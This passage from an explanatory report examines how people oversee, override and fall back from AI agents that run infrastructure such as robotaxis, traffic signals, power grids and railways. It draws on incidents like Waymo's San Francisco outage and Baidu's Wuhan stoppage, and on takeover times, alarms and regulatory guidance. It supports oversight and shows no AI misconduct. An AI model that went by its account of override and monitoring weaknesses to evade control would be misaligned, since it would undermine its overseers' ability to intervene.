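| Freight train scheduled ahead of five expresses | 10 min | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min | 30 min | 60 min |

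Even a highly trained person could not replace the relay, so people can only choose its settings beforehand and restore power afterwards. On the solar feeder, the operator is quick enough, but the inverters collect new commands only every five minutes, so a faster link would help more than a faster operator. Staff can take over the signal plan in time only if they notice the queue in less than eight minutes, because the other three steps take five. If they took 20 minutes to notice, the queue would already have blocked the next junction. The dispatcher has plenty of time if somebody checks the timetable before the freight train leaves.

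Some takeovers can fail the condition even when the average meets it. If takeovers at the traffic centre are equally likely to take any time from 4 to 16 minutes, the average is 10, but a quarter of them take longer than 13 minutes and come too late.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday afternoon, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The electricity company PG&E said the outage began at 1.09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its driving software relies on learned models, so the cars were AI agents acting in a closed loop. They didn't control the traffic lights, but any car that stopped in a junction would take up road that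 other people needed.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

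Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with the signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or recall them to depots. Between noon and 11 p.m. the fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

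The city's records show that the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2.20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. A stopped car held up an ambulance dispatched at 5.14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a separate fire. Waymo cars obstructed public transport in seven incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on all of the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because its cars were still on the streets.

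Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars' removal. Waymo had some warning of this problem, since SFMTA recounts that in June 2025 dispatchers called five times and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

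At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to the hotline, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority. The city's main way of interrupting the fleet therefore failed just when the fleet itself most needed help. (SFCTA also writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.)

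Waymo's account of a backlog is more specific than experts' early suspicion that the cars had lost their mobile phone connection. It also fits the view of Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo is right that its software handled most dark signals correctly. But each car that waited for a person could block a street, so even a low rate of requests per crossing was enough to cause serious disruption.

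### How the backlog grows

Suppose ten remote staff each answer one request a minute, so together they clear 600 an hour. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 2,000 an hour, the backlog after *T* hours is

(2,000 − 600) × *T*

The backlog grows by 1,400 requests an hour. Staff who answer 600 requests an hour, in order, would take 2 hours and 20 minutes (1,400 ÷ 600) to reach one sent at the end of the first hour. If demand fell to 300 an hour after the first hour, they would need 4 hours and 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

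The formula exaggerates the backlog of a small fleet, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. The backlog then stops growing only because so many cars are stuck. The formula also leaves out how the cars affect one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would.

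The company in this example would need 34 staff to keep up, more than three times its usual number. Reducing the number of requests may be easier. If an alert went off after ten minutes, the backlog would be about 233 requests. If the company then told every car about the power cut and this removed four in five new requests, only 400 an hour would arrive, and the ten staff could clear the backlog in 70 minutes.

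Sorting requests by urgency would help even sooner. If 5% of the 2,000 requests came from cars blocking an ambulance or a tram, there would be 100 urgent requests an hour. One of the ten staff becomes free every six seconds on average, so those cars would get help almost immediately, however long the ordinary queue was.

Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for the real event. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough on a normal day, when cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many need it at once.

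### Changes since the power cut

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. It also told the March hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by priority. These changes address the backlog, but fewer requests also mean that cars cross more dark junctions without a person's confirmation, so safety there depends more on the software.

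Regulators have responded more with new requirements than with findings about the cause. In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service, asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August, it approved the company's updated safety plan and its expansion. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut, but CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rules that the objection was outside the scope of that review and that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees whether the cars drive safely. Since 1 July 2026, the DMV's new rules have required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

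Three days after that rule took effect, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides for public safety workers reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Waymo's statement did not address the overrides.

In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, it stopped all service there before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Withdrawing early is a good use of human judgement because cars already in the depot don't need rescuing. But the city also loses the service, which would matter more if many people came to depend on it.

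### Lost skill, alarms and misplaced trust

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on conventional automation in factories and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is hard for people to take over. Designers automate the routine work and leave people the situations the designers could not foresee. But operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill to do it, and the situations in which they have to take over are likely to be the hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

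Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from an agent in the middle of an emergency has no time to do this. People's attention also fades within about half an hour when they watch a screen on which little happens. An operator who supervises a reliable agent may therefore be slowest at the first step, which is noticing that something is wrong.

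Alarms are supposed to help operators take over in time, but a single fault can set off so many that the operator can't tell which one matters, which engineers call an alarm flood. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. The safety expert Richard Kuprewicz told Inside Climate News (*Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*) that 99 out of 100 pipeline leak alarms are false. At that rate, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time but would miss every leak that set one off.

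Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not report it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a conventional computer aid that pointed out events. When the aid missed an event, students using it were much more likely to miss the event than students working without the aid. An operator who has seen an agent make a thousand good proposals has good reason to read the next one less carefully.

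Recent evidence from professional operators is limited. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Europe's Rail, 2026) studied automatic train operation, in which software drives the train but need not use a learned model. In a Dutch simulation with several kinds of staff, automation increased the workload of traffic and network controllers because the information it provided did not match their existing traffic-management system and procedures. The report also warns that jobs which turn into monitoring can lead to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. Automation can therefore leave some staff with too little to do while overloading others, who may include the control-room staff who have to handle an emergency.

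In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had expert instructors assess AI agents in a simulator, using a certified course for trainee controllers. The assessment is a demanding test of how well an agent directs aircraft, but it doesn't measure whether a controller could take over from the agent in time.

The EU project AI4REALNET comes closer to addressing that question. It develops AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, including agents that assist people and agents that act alone. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to a presentation by AI4REALNET (2026). CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes an evaluation plan with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The plan tests the AI with simulated failures and cyberattacks, and separately measures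 operators' workload and trust. The most useful result would be how long operators take to detect and correct a bad action, including in the slowest cases. Workload and trust ratings alone cannot show this, since an operator may feel comfortable with an agent and still react too late.

### When the people are wrong

Human controllers also fail. On 25 July 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during the last stages of a planned shutdown. Its operator, Enbridge, used conventional automation, and people in a control room in Edmonton, Canada, made the decisions. They received several alarms straight away but did not follow the company's procedure for a suspected leak, according to PHMSA (2012), the US pipeline regulator. They blamed column separation, a gap in the oil that forms when pressure drops and can produce similar readings. The mistake was plausible because the line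 had had three such gaps in the previous year.

The pipeline stood idle for about ten hours as planned. A new shift then restarted it twice to try to close the supposed gap, once for an hour and once for at least 45 minutes, according to Michigan Public (2012). The company learned of the rupture from a telephone call more than 17 hours after it happened. About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, and the two restarts accounted for 81% of it, according to NTSB's *Marshall, Michigan* (2012).

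Enbridge had a rule meant to prevent this. In 1991 its staff had made the same misreading and pumped oil into a ruptured line in Minnesota for more than an hour. The company then adopted a ten-minute limit on operating with unexplained readings of this kind, according to The Tyee (2012). But the limit relied on the people whose judgement it was meant to constrain. Assuming the oil escaped at a steady rate, a device that stopped the pumps ten minutes into each restart would have reduced the oil released during the restarts from 683,000 gallons to roughly 130,000.

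People can also cause an AI agent to reverse a correct decision. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. A remote worker, prompted to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo has said that its software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so here. An agent that has already stopped safely should need stronger evidence than one person's answer before it moves.

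### Should a person approve every action?

Approval has a major advantage over interruption because a rejected command does no harm. A person may also know something that no gate checks, such as that a school is closing early or a crew is working on a line. Engineers can learn from the rejected proposals where the agent is weak. For slow decisions that are hard to reverse, such as switching off a feeder for maintenance, a few minutes' delay matters little.

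The disadvantages of having a person review each action grow with the number of actions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which ten are dangerous. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each needs 83 hours to review them all. If the operator catches 70% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly rejects 1% of the safe ones, the operator approves three dangerous commands and blocks about 100 safe ones.

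Suppose a safety gate refers only 500 proposals to the operator, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. The operator can spend five minutes on each, or about 42 hours in total. If the extra time raises the detection rate to 90%, the operator catches about eight of the ten dangerous proposals and wrongly rejects only about five good ones. Selective approval is better here only because the gate refers nearly all the dangerous proposals. If false data led it to refer only four of them, the operator would catch three or four of the ten, about half as many as by reading every proposal.

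Requiring approval can also cause harm through delay, as it did in San Francisco when Waymo's cars waited for confirmations, which were a form of approval. Approval is safe only if the system can wait safely. A grid agent can usually leave a switch where it is for ten minutes, but a car cannot stay in the middle of a junction that long. Before requiring approval, an operator should therefore work out what happens if nobody answers.

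### Building an override that works

The override should not depend on the agent or on the staff who answer the agent's routine questions. At a traffic centre with 2,000 junctions, it might send its own signal, over a separate link, that makes the roadside cabinets ignore the agent's commands. The override needs backup power, and its screens should show measurements that do not pass through the agent. Emergency services should have their own line to someone with the authority to act, so that they never wait behind routine requests.

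A control centre needs enough staff for the largest number of simultaneous takeovers the operator can reasonably foresee. If a fault forces staff to take over 200 junctions and each person can manage five by hand, the centre needs 40 people. With four on duty, it could run only 20 junctions, and the other 180 would need a preset plan that is safe without anyone watching. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Carrier Management (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A second control room would help with a local power cut or a lost connection, but would help less with a surge in takeovers unless it also had spare staff.

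People have to practise taking over under realistic conditions, with too many alarms, a busy telephone line and an agent that is still sending commands. SFMTA wants driverless-car companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies, both in discussion exercises and on the road. Operators should also run some equipment by hand during normal shifts to keep up their skills. A few successful drills are weak evidence that a team is reliable, because even after 20 successes in 20 drills, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

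An operator who can only switch off everything may hesitate too long, because shutting down over a false alarm would be very disruptive. The override should therefore be able to act on one district or one kind of command. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the DMV used a partial restriction in November 2026, when it ordered Waymo off California's freeways after problems in construction zones.

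When a person takes over only part of a system, the agents running the rest can work against them. For example, if a person lengthens the green light at one junction to clear a queue, an agent at the next junction may hold back the extra traffic. That agent should receive the person's settings as fixed conditions to plan around, and no agent should regain control of the first junction until the person hands it back.

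## What happens when the agent is switched off

An agent may stop controlling its equipment because a person takes over, the software crashes or the network link fails. The equipment then goes to a fallback state. Engineers have to choose that state beforehand, because there may be nobody available to choose it at the time. The choice depends mainly on whether the process can stop.

### Which systems can stop

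Traffic signals can flash red, and trains can halt at a platform. Both are safe for a while, but they cause delays. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour reach a junction that can handle only 600 when every driver has to stop at flashing red. The queue grows by 400 vehicles an hour and fills a 300-metre street in about six minutes.

A power grid can't pause, because generation has to match demand every second. If water pumps stop, raised tanks may maintain pressure for some hours. After that, taps run dry, firefighters lose their supply, and dirty groundwater can seep into leaking pipes. Aircraft in flight also need continuous control, although controllers can keep other aircraft on the ground. Many operators can similarly refuse new demand while they serve people who can't wait.

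### Five fallback states

| Fallback state | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Conditions change slowly and the gap is short | Demand is moving, or the last command was the mistake |
| Return to a fixed schedule | Demand follows a daily pattern | An accident, storm or large event has changed the pattern |
| Hand over to simpler automation | The simpler program has its own sensors and settings | It has the same fault as the agent |
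| Run manually | Staff have practised and the work is slow | Work arrives faster than staff can do it |
| Stop | People can wait safely where they are | Stopping blocks a road or cuts off a supply |

How long equipment can hold its last value depends on the process. Take the 50 Hz grid from the car-charger example, and suppose that every power station held its output while demand rose by *r* megawatts per second. After *t* seconds the frequency would have fallen by

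*r* × *t*² × *f*₀ ÷ (4 × *H* × *S*)

If demand rose by 20 MW a minute, the frequency would be half a hertz too low after two minutes. In practice, each large power station has a governor, a conventional device that raises output when the frequency falls. If the agent only sets schedules, its last schedule can therefore stay in place for much longer, provided the governors work without the agent.

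The fallback should depend on why the agent's control ended, because holding the agent's last command is the wrong choice if someone switched it off for giving a bad one. A pump that loses its link to the agent might hold its speed for two minutes and then move gradually to a fixed schedule, but after a human override it would start moving to the schedule at once.

The handover to simpler automation can also cause trouble. If an agent is running a pump at 60 litres a second and the backup program starts at 40, the sudden change may send a pressure wave down the pipe. The backup should start from the pump's current speed and adjust from there.

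### Stopping in the middle of the road

When a driverless car stops as a fallback, it is only as safe as the place where it stops. On the evening of 31 March 2026, taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, halted in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Like Waymo's cars, the taxis are AI agents acting in a closed loop.

At least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to a traffic police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m. and later said that nobody had been injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some passengers waited nearly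 two hours.

The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A commentary on the news site iFeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. It gives no source for the lost connection, although a passenger quoted by FintecDaily recalled customer service blaming a network fault. If the account is right, one remote failure stopped cars that may still have been able to pull over.

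Regulators responded before anyone had published a cause for the outage. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and other agencies stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles and required local governments to strengthen safety reviews. According to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*, companies could not add robotaxis, start pilots or expand to more cities, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China was authorising robotaxis again by late July. In August, Apollo Go resumed a limited service in Wuhan's outer districts.

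According to iFeng, a draft national standard would address the suspected weakness by requiring a car's on-board system to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance. That rule is sensible whatever happened in Wuhan. But the cause there hasn't been published, so other companies can't check whether their fleets have the same fault.

### A backup that repeats the fault

Britain's air-traffic failure of 28 August 2023 involved conventional automation with no learned model. It began in a system that reads airlines' flight plans, works out where each aircraft will enter and leave UK airspace, and sends that part of the route to controllers. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the system's shutdown to one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

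The airline's plan did not list the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, so the program looked for the next point along the route that the plan did list. It found a match for the code DVL, which stood for Deauville in France. But in the airline's plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. Because this put the exit before the entry, the program disconnected itself to keep false data from the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both were out of service within about 20 seconds.

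The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them well against a fire or a broken disk. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so they had no protection against a programming error. NATS, the company that runs the system, had specified that it must cope with duplicate codes, but the manufacturer's programmers missed the requirement.

The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean record of that length puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 5 million plans. At roughly 3 million plans a year, that record is still compatible with a failure every 20 months.

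NATS had to type in flight data by hand, which cut the number of plans it could process from about 800 an hour to 60. Controllers' screens held data for the next four hours, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route, so staff used most of their manual entries to update flights already in the air. From 11 a.m. airlines could fly only 360 flights an hour through UK airspace. The limit fell to 60 at 12.20 p.m. and 30 at 1 p.m.

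The review found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million. Manual operation kept flying safe only because NATS could also reduce the number of flights. A power company usually can't ask most of its customers to put off using electricity for several hours.

Restarting the computers did not help, because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue and shut the system down each time engineers reconnected it. They took more than four hours to call the manufacturer, and its engineers estimate that they found the solution within 30 minutes. The review panel thought the system should have quarantined the plan and continued with the others. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were at fault. That uncertainty justifies raising an alarm, but it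 is a weak reason to give the backup the same input that has just disabled the main system.

An input that causes an AI agent to fail is likely to affect a backup copy of the same agent. But a backup that is completely separate from the main system can lack the information it needs to do its job, as the standby computer at Tsuen Wan did. That information should preferably be rebuilt from an independent source and checked before the backup takes over.

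### Trains that could run but had no plan

On Sunday 3 April 2022, the main Dutch rail operator, NS, stopped its domestic trains for the rest of the day after its planning systems failed. The systems were conventional programs that showed staff where trains and crews were and let them rearrange both after a disruption. *Digitaal gestrand* (2022), an evaluation by the Dutch crisis-management institute COT, describes how the fault led to a national shutdown.

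The systems failed at 9.37 a.m., but trains could still follow the timetable as long as nothing else went wrong. At about 11 a.m. staff in the national control centre agreed to stop all NS trains in an orderly way if there was an incident, since trains might otherwise get stuck where passengers could not get out. An overhead line broke at 11.54 a.m., and two of the busiest stations quickly filled with trains. Staff ordered the stop at noon. They had practised it, and passengers left the trains safely.

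They had not prepared a way to run a smaller service. NS used to keep "code red tables", physical tables where staff at each control post recorded stranded trains and crews by hand, but abandoned them because the timetable had become too complex and centralised. Regional and international trains kept running that day, mainly because their simpler timetables needed fewer changes, which staff could make by hand. COT could not determine whether NS could have run shuttle trains safely, given the risk of overcrowding and the lack of maintenance information. But crisis teams barely considered running them, partly because IT staff kept predicting that the systems would soon be back.

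NS had backup computers too, but the fault did not trigger an automatic switch to them. According to Bell Labs Consulting's *Dutch Railways Resilience Audit* (2022), nobody had set up monitoring for that type of fault. Engineers switched by hand at 12.38 p.m., after the computers had been down for three hours. They found that the updates sent since 9.37 a.m. had been lost, so the screens still showed trains that had been cancelled. At about 3 p.m. they tried to load a fresh traffic plan, but this failed. Specialists then had to correct the data by hand, and it did not match the railway again until about 9.10 p.m., so the system was unusable for eleven and a half hours in total.

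### When every machine protects itself

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which involved only conventional controls, shows what can happen when stopping is the fallback for many machines at once. Disconnecting at high voltage protects a generator from damage, but the grid loses any help the generator was giving to keep the voltage down.

Generators can absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, as well as supply it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the investigators appointed by Europe's grid operators, describes a loop:

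1. High voltage disconnects some generators.
2. The grid loses the reactive power they were absorbing.
3. Less power flows through some lines, which also raises the voltage.
4. The higher voltage disconnects more generators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
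| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | Complete blackout |

The last time in the table comes from Digital Substation, a trade publication. The order of individual disconnections is less certain than it appears in the table, because some power stations had no fault recordings and not all clocks were accurate enough to establish the sequence, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026).

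Many generators had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements. Better settings would probably have kept some generators connected for longer, but the panel blames a combination of causes. One was that Spain let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, close to the voltage at which generators disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420 kV.

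Operators could lower the voltage by manually connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. This helped to stabilise the voltage until 12:32, but operators had earlier disconnected some reactors because the voltage was low during oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest because only 22 seconds passed between the loss of generation in Granada and the separation from Europe. Manual control could keep up with the morning's slower changes, but such a fast voltage rise needed automatic equipment.

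Many solar and wind plants could not provide that response because they kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. The grid's emergency plan also disconnected customers automatically, which is the usual remedy for low frequency. Disconnecting them could not correct the high voltage, and may have raised it further by removing equipment that absorbs reactive power.

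In Virginia in 2024, separate protective devices acted at the same time without a common command. AI agents could do the same if each one switches its equipment off when a measurement leaves the range it was trained on. Engineers should simulate all the agents going to their fallback states at once, and give some of them a fallback that keeps supporting the grid.

### Keeping the fallback separate

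The fallback that takes over from the agent should not share its software, live data or network. At a road junction, the fallback could be a conventional timing program in the roadside cabinet, with its own stored plan and local detectors. The signals would then keep working if the agent crashed, the traffic centre lost power or the link between the centre and the junction failed.

Even a fixed schedule depends on a clock. Suppose the signal cabinets at two junctions normally set their clocks over the failed network. If the clocks each drift by two seconds a day in opposite directions, the junctions could be 20 seconds out of step after five days. Cars released by one green light would then meet a red at the next. A satellite receiver in each cabinet would avoid this, as long as it does not get its signal through the agent's network.

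The switch to the fallback also has to be independent of the agent. NS's backup was available but did not start, because the failed component reported no error. A device in the cabinet could check for a fresh, valid command every minute and switch to the stored plan after three are missing. That would catch a silent crash without diagnosing it. Detecting an agent that is still sending bad commands would require a separate check.

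### Switching off one area at a time

If only one district's agent is faulty, an operator should be able to switch it off without losing the others. This works only if switching it off doesn't require stopping a server that the other agents depend on. Updating the districts' software on different days also helps, so that a new fault doesn't reach all of them at once.

An area cut off from the grid has to be able to run by itself. On 4 July 2025, an overloaded line serving an area in the Czech Republic disconnected, and the area's other two connections tripped. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), the isolated area collapsed at once because its generation and demand were too far apart. Automatically disconnecting customers could not prevent the collapse.

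An operator could switch off an agent in an area that imports much of its electricity, but the area should stay connected to the rest of the grid. For example, a hypothetical area that uses 1,000 MW and generates 400 MW would be 600 MW short if it were disconnected. If its spinning generators store 2,400 MW-seconds of energy, frequency would fall at 600 × 50 ÷ (2 × 2,400), or about 6 Hz per second. It would drop from 50 Hz to 47.5 Hz in 0.4 seconds, leaving almost no time to disconnect customers.

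For traffic signals, the boundary should run along streets with room for a queue. If it cuts through a series of closely spaced junctions, the agent on one side may send traffic faster than the fixed plan on the other can clear it.

### Bringing the agent back

A restarted agent should not take control until someone has checked its data about the network against independent measurements. NS's planning screens came back online more than eight hours before the information on them was correct. An agent acting on similar data might have assigned crews to trains that were not there.

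After that check, the agent can run without acting, then control one district, and then the rest. The operator needs to return control gradually because the network may still be recovering. NATS began to ease its flight limits at 3.24 p.m. and lifted the last at 6.03 p.m. After the Iberian blackout, engineers restarted power stations in separate parts of the grid, called islands, before joining the islands. Spain had eight islands running by 3.30 p.m., according to Power Peak Digest, although some first attempts to restart failed.

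A staggered return can conflict with the needs of stranded passengers. On Sunday evening, NS decided to wait until Monday to resume service because it did not have enough staff to both run a few late trains and prepare a normal morning service. Monday's trains ran almost normally, but passengers had to find their own way home on Sunday. COT found the decision understandable given NS's priorities, but recommended that NS reconsider those priorities. An operator should make this choice in advance and tell the public, so that people can plan around it.

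### Practising without the agent

A fallback can break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on a normal day. If such faults appear at an average rate of *λ* a year and a full test every *T* years finds and fixes them, the chance that the fallback is broken at a random moment is roughly

*λ* × *T* ÷ 2

If a backup breaks once every ten years on average and is tested yearly, it has a 5% chance of being broken when needed. Monthly tests reduce the chance to about 0.4%. If nobody tests it for ten years, the chance that it has broken by then is about 63%.

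The test has to include the people and the whole chain of equipment. NS had rehearsed an orderly stop, which worked, but it had not rehearsed a reduced service and so could not offer one. Bell Labs Consulting recommended that NS regularly test the switch to backup systems with all its suppliers. According to Digital Substation, the experts' recommendations after the Iberian blackout included testing every three years whether power stations can restart without outside power. The operator of a traffic agent might run one district on its stored plan for an hour each month. Drivers would lose some time, but the operator would learn before an emergency how much traffic the plan can handle.

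### The cost of old systems and skills

Keeping a full manual service ready is expensive. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of its automated flight-plan processing would require about 200 more staff during the seven busiest months and cost £10.75 million a year. Given the cost of the 2023 failure, the scheme would pay for itself only if it prevented a similar failure every seven to nine years. NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The review panel agreed that the full scheme was not justified but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

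A partial fallback may be better value. Raising manual capacity from 60 plans an hour to 200, a quarter of normal, would cost about £2.6 million a year if costs rose in proportion. COT likewise suggested that NS prepare a timetable with about 25% of its usual trains. Operators should first decide which journeys or customers they must serve, since a quarter of normal service is much more useful if it reaches hospitals and airports.

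Paying for engineers to be on site may be a better investment than paying for typists. The UK failure happened on a public holiday, when the engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Keeping such engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel recommended considering on-site cover for busy periods such as the summer.

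Old equipment also depends on people who remember how it works. The panel expected that, as staff retire, the expertise to maintain the UK's flight-plan system would be effectively gone by 2030. NATS plans to install the replacement that year, after missing an earlier target of 2015. An operator that keeps its old control system as a fallback for an AI agent will face the same problem and will have to train new people on a system they rarely use.

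## What rules require and what records must show

A fallback that staff rarely use is easy to cut from a budget, so some operators will neglect it unless a law or regulator requires it. So far, few rules deal specifically with AI agents that control infrastructure. The most detailed advice comes from government cybersecurity agencies and is voluntary. The main duties in the European Union's AI Act are binding but don't apply until December 2027.

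### Guidance from the cybersecurity agencies

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology with seven other agencies. Four of its recommendations bear directly on control:

- Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly.
- Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety.
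- Add the new ways in which the system can fail, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to existing safety and emergency plans.
- Log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.

The guidance leaves room for closed-loop control, because "limit" is weaker than "forbid". The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

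The guidance states that it imposes no requirements, and it leaves numerical limits to operators. Its few figures, such as a 25% cut in downtime, come from an invented example about generator maintenance. To choose a threshold, operators need some knowledge of how the agent normally behaves. Suppose Tennessee had decided to take the learned speed-limit policy on Interstate 24 out of service whenever the guards changed more than 5% of its decisions in an hour. At the 70 mph gantries, the guards changed about 7% of decisions in the westbound morning peak and 13.5% in the eastbound afternoon peak, so Tennessee would have shut the policy off in a typical rush hour, when drivers most needed the signs.

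*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published in May 2026 by agencies from five countries, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would rule out an agent that switches power feeders. But the document mainly covers language-model agents in office IT, and for governance it refers operators of physical equipment back to the December guidance. It is less relevant to a small learned controller like the one on Interstate 24.

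The May guidance is also more specific about approval. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's consent. They should classify actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and require consent before any high-impact action. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), written for electricity companies, similarly sorts uses of AI into four levels of consequence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, calls for ways to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

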